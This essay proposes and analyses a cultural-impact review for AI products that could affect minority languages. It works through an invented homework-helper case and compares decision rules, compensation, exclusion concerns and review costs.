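*The Welsh Language Standards (No. 8) Regulations 2022* require some organisations in Wales, when they make or revise a policy, to consider how it would affect people's opportunities to use Welsh and how they could shape it to make those effects positive. The Welsh Language Commissioner's *List of factors to consider when assessing the impact of policy decisions* calls for a "conscientious effort", with more effort likely to be necessary where the language is locally significant or sensitive and where the effects are larger. Organisations must also keep a record of what they considered. The standards require only consideration, so an organisation can still adopt a policy that harms Welsh.

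The voluntary *Akwé: Kon* guidelines (Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, 2004) describe a fuller procedure for assessing developments, such as mines, that may affect land used by indigenous and local communities. Assessors first decide whether a project needs an assessment and what it should cover. They then study the likely effects and ways to reduce them, report their findings, and monitor the project after the decision. A cultural impact assessment covers the community's way of life, including its languages, customs and beliefs. The community participates fully and may carry out the assessment itself.

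Assessors can usually tell which communities are near a mine, but a general-purpose model may affect thousands of communities at once. In 2025 the United Nations special rapporteur on cultural rights recommended "cultural rights impact assessments" of AI projects, but the recommendation doesn't include steps for carrying them out. The procedure below combines existing ones in a new way and is untested.

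### What a review would do

Suppose a developer plans to launch a homework helper in a country where a million people are likely to use it. The country includes a community of 10,000 people with its own language. Use of the language declined for decades but is now stable, and 60% of the community's parents speak it to their toddlers.

The review starts with a short screening, because no developer can investigate every language. Raman and colleagues suggest deciding which AI systems to regulate for fairness by considering how severe the harm could be, whether people can avoid the system, how widely it is used, and who bears the burden. The same considerations work for screening. In this case, the language is fragile, pupils can't easily avoid the helper if their school adopts it, and any loss would fall on one small community. The developer should also open a review if an organisation of speakers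 gives good reasons for one.

Screening should come before the main training run, while the team can still change its data. Stanford's ethics review uses grant money as a "lever for reflection" (*ESR*, 2021). A developer could hold back a project's computing budget in the same way.

If the screening raises concerns, the reviewers collect evidence. They test the helper in both languages, check how varied its answers are, ask schools how pupils would use it, and arrange a survey of parents before the launch. They then rate the possible harm. UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023), a questionnaire mainly for officials who buy AI systems, has separate ratings for a harm's gravity, extent, likelihood and "remediability". Its timescales run from short-term to intergenerational, so reviewers could record the kind of slow harm that American ethics committees leave out. UNESCO also asks whether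 something other than AI could achieve the same aim, which here might be better textbooks in the small language.

Next, the developer announces its plan in the small language and gives people enough time to respond. The *Akwé: Kon* guidelines call for women, young people and elders to take part, with enough money and technical help to do so. UNESCO also asks who needs the tool most and who has the least power to influence it; a blind pupil might be both. The *Akwé: Kon* guidelines also suggest a process for a community to accept or oppose a project, although this community may have nobody with the authority to do so.

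The reviewers can then recommend releasing the helper as planned, changing it, trying it in a few schools first, leaving out a feature, or withholding it. They can also attach conditions, such as paying for teaching materials. Suppose one promising change is to make the helper as good at schoolwork in the small language as in the national one. This would make answers slightly slower for everybody.

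The developer's promises need to be binding. Waeiss and colleagues report that when a project raises complex ethical issues, the European Research Council writes the researchers' commitments into the grant contract. A developer could sign a contract with an organisation that the speakers accept, and publish the reasons for its release decision. Someone outside the company should check that record and hear appeals. The Welsh Language Commissioner, for example, has examined how organisations carry out their duty to consider the language.

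Before launch, the developer also has to decide when it would stop offering the helper. UNESCO asks which cases are extreme enough to justify stopping a system immediately and which call for investigation and redress. The developer could promise to investigate if the share of parents who speak the language to their toddlers falls below 55%, and to withdraw the helper from schools if it falls below 50%. A fall wouldn't prove that the helper had caused it, so a promise that required such proof might never take effect. But few companies would agree to withdraw a product for a decline they may not have caused, so a pause in new school contracts during the investigation may be the most a community can get.

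### Three ways to decide

Suppose the reviewers could measure every effect in units of well-being. If the developer releases the helper as planned, each of the 1,000,000 users gains 1 unit and each of the 10,000 community members loses 20, after counting any benefit they get from the helper. The change reduces the users' total gain by 50,000 units and halves the community's loss. The last column is an invented forecast for ten years after the decision.

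| | Users | Community | Total | Largest loss per person | Parents who speak the language to toddlers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release as planned | +1,000,000 | −200,000 | 800,000 | 20 | 44% |
| Release with the change | +950,000 | −100,000 | 850,000 | 10 | 52% |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60% |

Reviewers who want the greatest total benefit would release the helper with the change. They assume that a unit of benefit is worth the same whoever gets it, and that gains to some people can make up for losses to others. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls objected that this reasoning treats a society as if it were one person. One person can sensibly accept a loss today for a larger gain tomorrow, but here the users gain and the community loses.

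Reviewers who want to protect whoever loses most withhold the helper, and their second choice is the change. They assume that the users' total gain doesn't matter if anyone loses. By the same reasoning, they would withhold a product that helped a billion people and left one person a single unit worse off.

That is an extreme way to favour the worst-off, and it differs from Rawls's. He was discussing a society's basic institutions, and by the worst-off he meant the people with the poorest prospects, not those who lose most from one decision. The difference can reverse the result. Suppose the community's members start with 100 units each and the poorest users with 50, and releasing the helper as planned would leave the members with 80 and the poorest users with 51. The poorest users would still be the worst-off, so reviewers who put them first would release the helper as planned and rank withholding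 last.

A third rule sets a floor for use of the language. Suppose speakers and linguists judge that the language probably won't survive if fewer than half of parents use it with their toddlers. The reviewers reject any option that would take the share below 50%, then choose the largest total among the rest. Here, they reject the original plan and release the helper with the change. This rule assumes that somebody can measure the health of the language and justify the floor. With a floor of 40% every option would pass, and with a floor of 55% only withholding would. The rule also needs a provision for languages already below the floor, perhaps that a release must not make things worse.

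Reviewers rank the change above the original plan whether they maximise the total or protect whoever loses most, so they can reject the original plan without deciding which rule is right.

Compensation could also narrow the disagreement about withholding. The *Akwé: Kon* guidelines include it among the ways to deal with a project's harm, and the special rapporteur recommends sharing benefits with communities whose work AI developers use. If each community member received something worth 10 units after the change, at the users' expense, the users would still be 0.85 units ahead on average and nobody would lose. Reviewers who wanted to protect the biggest losers would no longer have a reason to withhold the helper. But a payment worth 20 units each would make the original plan look just as harmless, even though the language would still fall below the floor, so reviewers who think money can't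 replace a language need the floor as well.

These figures are also based on the loss being certain. If the helper had only a 40% chance of causing that loss, the change would make users lose 50,000 units and let the community avoid an expected loss of 40,000. Releasing the helper as planned would then give the largest expected total, 920,000 compared with 910,000 with the change. A trial in a few schools could help the reviewers estimate that chance, though two years may be too short to reveal a change in family habits.

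### Are results by group enough?

Some developers might prefer to report results for each language and fix the gaps without studying communities, which would be cheaper. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) argues against relying on individual assessments. It maintains that when models persistently misread the emotions of a demographic group, the harm exceeds the sum of the individual errors, and that safety frameworks focused on individuals are badly suited to dealing with it. The conclusion may be right, but the example is weak support for assessing communities, because evaluators would find the problem if they reported errors by group.

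The homework helper is a better example, because it could answer every child well while the language still declined at home. *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (2024) recommends that evaluations include harms to language varieties. Such evaluations could show that a model keeps replying in the standard language to people who write in a dialect, but they wouldn't show what parents speak at home. Complaints wouldn't either, because, as Raman and colleagues point out, incident reports miss subtle, pervasive problems such as erasure.

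A developer could usefully add a survey of family language use to its results by group. The survey would measure the condition of something the community shares, so the assessment would go beyond individuals sorted into groups. Results by group are still the right place to start, because they take few resources to produce and reveal harms that a language survey would miss, such as dangerous medical advice.

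### Withholding and exclusion

If a developer keeps a model from a community in order to protect its language, the members lose help that everybody else gets. Ethics committees made a similar mistake when they excluded pregnant women from trials to protect them. Speakers of small languages often want more access. The interviewees in *Ethical Considerations for Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages* (2023) generally felt that data and research results should be accessible to the community that speaks the language. The special rapporteur also criticises developers for limited access, saying that tools in languages other than English improve very slowly because they are less profitable.

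Communities differ, however. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024) urges researchers to respect a community's decision about whether it needs a language model. Some communities don't want to share their language with outsiders, and the study of machine translation mentions a controversy over a Hopi dictionary. A model can also be built on the condition that it isn't released to the public. *Harnessing the Power of Artificial Intelligence to Vitalize Endangered Indigenous Languages* (2024) describes a project whose researchers don't release their data or models publicly, even to other AI researchers.

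That precedent concerns tools for particular languages. A company that sells a general-purpose model across a country can't easily keep it from 10,000 people there. It would also be wrong to try, since adults who wanted the model would go without it because of choices their neighbours might make. A developer could more reasonably hold back a narrower product, such as a version for schools, where adults already decide what pupils use. The exclusion objection is therefore very strong against withholding a whole model, but it hardly applies to the change in the invented case, which would give the community a better product.

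### Losses without a common scale

The units of well-being are a convenient fiction. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* that some options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. He thought that people who would sell a friendship at the right price don't understand what friendship is. Speakers might feel the same about being offered 10 units each to accept the decline of their language.

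Reviewers can often decide without an exact exchange rate. Let w be the number of units of users' gain needed to outweigh one unit of the community's loss. The value of each kind of release is then:

Release as planned = 1,000,000 − 200,000w

Release with the change = 950,000 − 100,000w

The change beats the original plan if w is above 0.5 and beats withholding if w is below 9.5. A reviewer who gives the community's losses the same weight as anyone else's and one who gives them nine times as much would both choose the change. Raz could reply that no such weight exists, but reviewers who think one does don't have to agree on its value.

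This works only because the developer has a good compromise. If it had to choose between the original plan and withholding, the answer would depend on whether w was above 5, and reasonable people could disagree about that.

Reviewers can also compare harms without adding them up. *HALF* (2025), a method for evaluating the fairness of language models, ranks uses partly by whether people can reverse the harm and how quickly bias leads to it. Judged by reversibility, the decline of the language deserves more caution than a delay to the helper. With a two-year delay, pupils miss two years of help, but a language that children have stopped learning is very hard to bring back. Ratings like these, and UNESCO's, don't determine how many small benefits outweigh one serious harm, so a biased reviewer still has a lot of discretion, which is another reason for the developer to publish its reasoning.

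### Scarce reviewers

Supporters of risk-based regulation want regulators to concentrate on the most serious dangers and leave minor ones alone. Fry explains that the approach is popular partly because regulators rarely have enough time or money. Ethics committees have the same problem. *Institutional community engagement leader perspectives on supporting ethical community-engaged research* reports interviews with university staff who support research done in partnership with communities. One interviewee had gathered from the local review board that its members could "barely keep their head above water". Boards often had to work through the same questions again for each new study because of staff turnover and poor records.

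If a developer has to choose, tests for biological weapons should come before surveys of parents. But the two tasks need different specialists, such as virologists and linguists, so they compete more for money and managers' attention than for staff. They can also happen at different times, because the final weapons tests need a nearly finished model and so fall in the weeks before a launch, while a developer can survey parents months earlier.

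Screening reduces the time spent on reviews. In Fry's example of European meat safety, inspectors examine an animal further only when a first check indicates a risk. If a developer spent two hours screening each of 200 languages and 300 hours on a full review of each of three, the total would be 1,300 hours, less than a year's work for one person. Real reviews might take much longer, but a public record of earlier decisions would at least save reviewers from starting again each time.

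### Small developers and small languages

Raman and colleagues warn that badly designed fairness rules can entrench large companies, which find it easier to comply. They want requirements to grow with both the possible harm and the resources of the organisation responsible. The *Akwé: Kon* guidelines similarly let small projects started by local people skip some steps. A teacher who builds a spelling checker for her own language shouldn't need a full review. A small company that sells a homework helper to every school in the community probably should have one, because being small doesn't limit the harm it can do there.

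A badly designed review requirement could also hurt small languages. Suppose a full review costs $200,000 and the developer earns $20,000 a year from users of one such language. If the requirement applied only to languages that a model officially supports, the developer could save money by dropping that language. Its speakers would then have to use the model in the national language, which could speed up the decline of their own. The requirement should therefore depend on where people will use a model, regardless of which languages it officially supports.

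Waeiss and colleagues worry about the burden consultation places on communities, which could grow if consultation became mandatory. If eight developers each launched three models a year and consulted the same community of 10,000 people about each one, that community would face 24 consultations a year. A public body could instead hold one review for all similar models and charge developers according to how much their models are used locally. Each developer would then have to answer only for what was different about its own product. Speakers would still give up evenings to discuss a problem they didn't create, and developers should pay them for that time.
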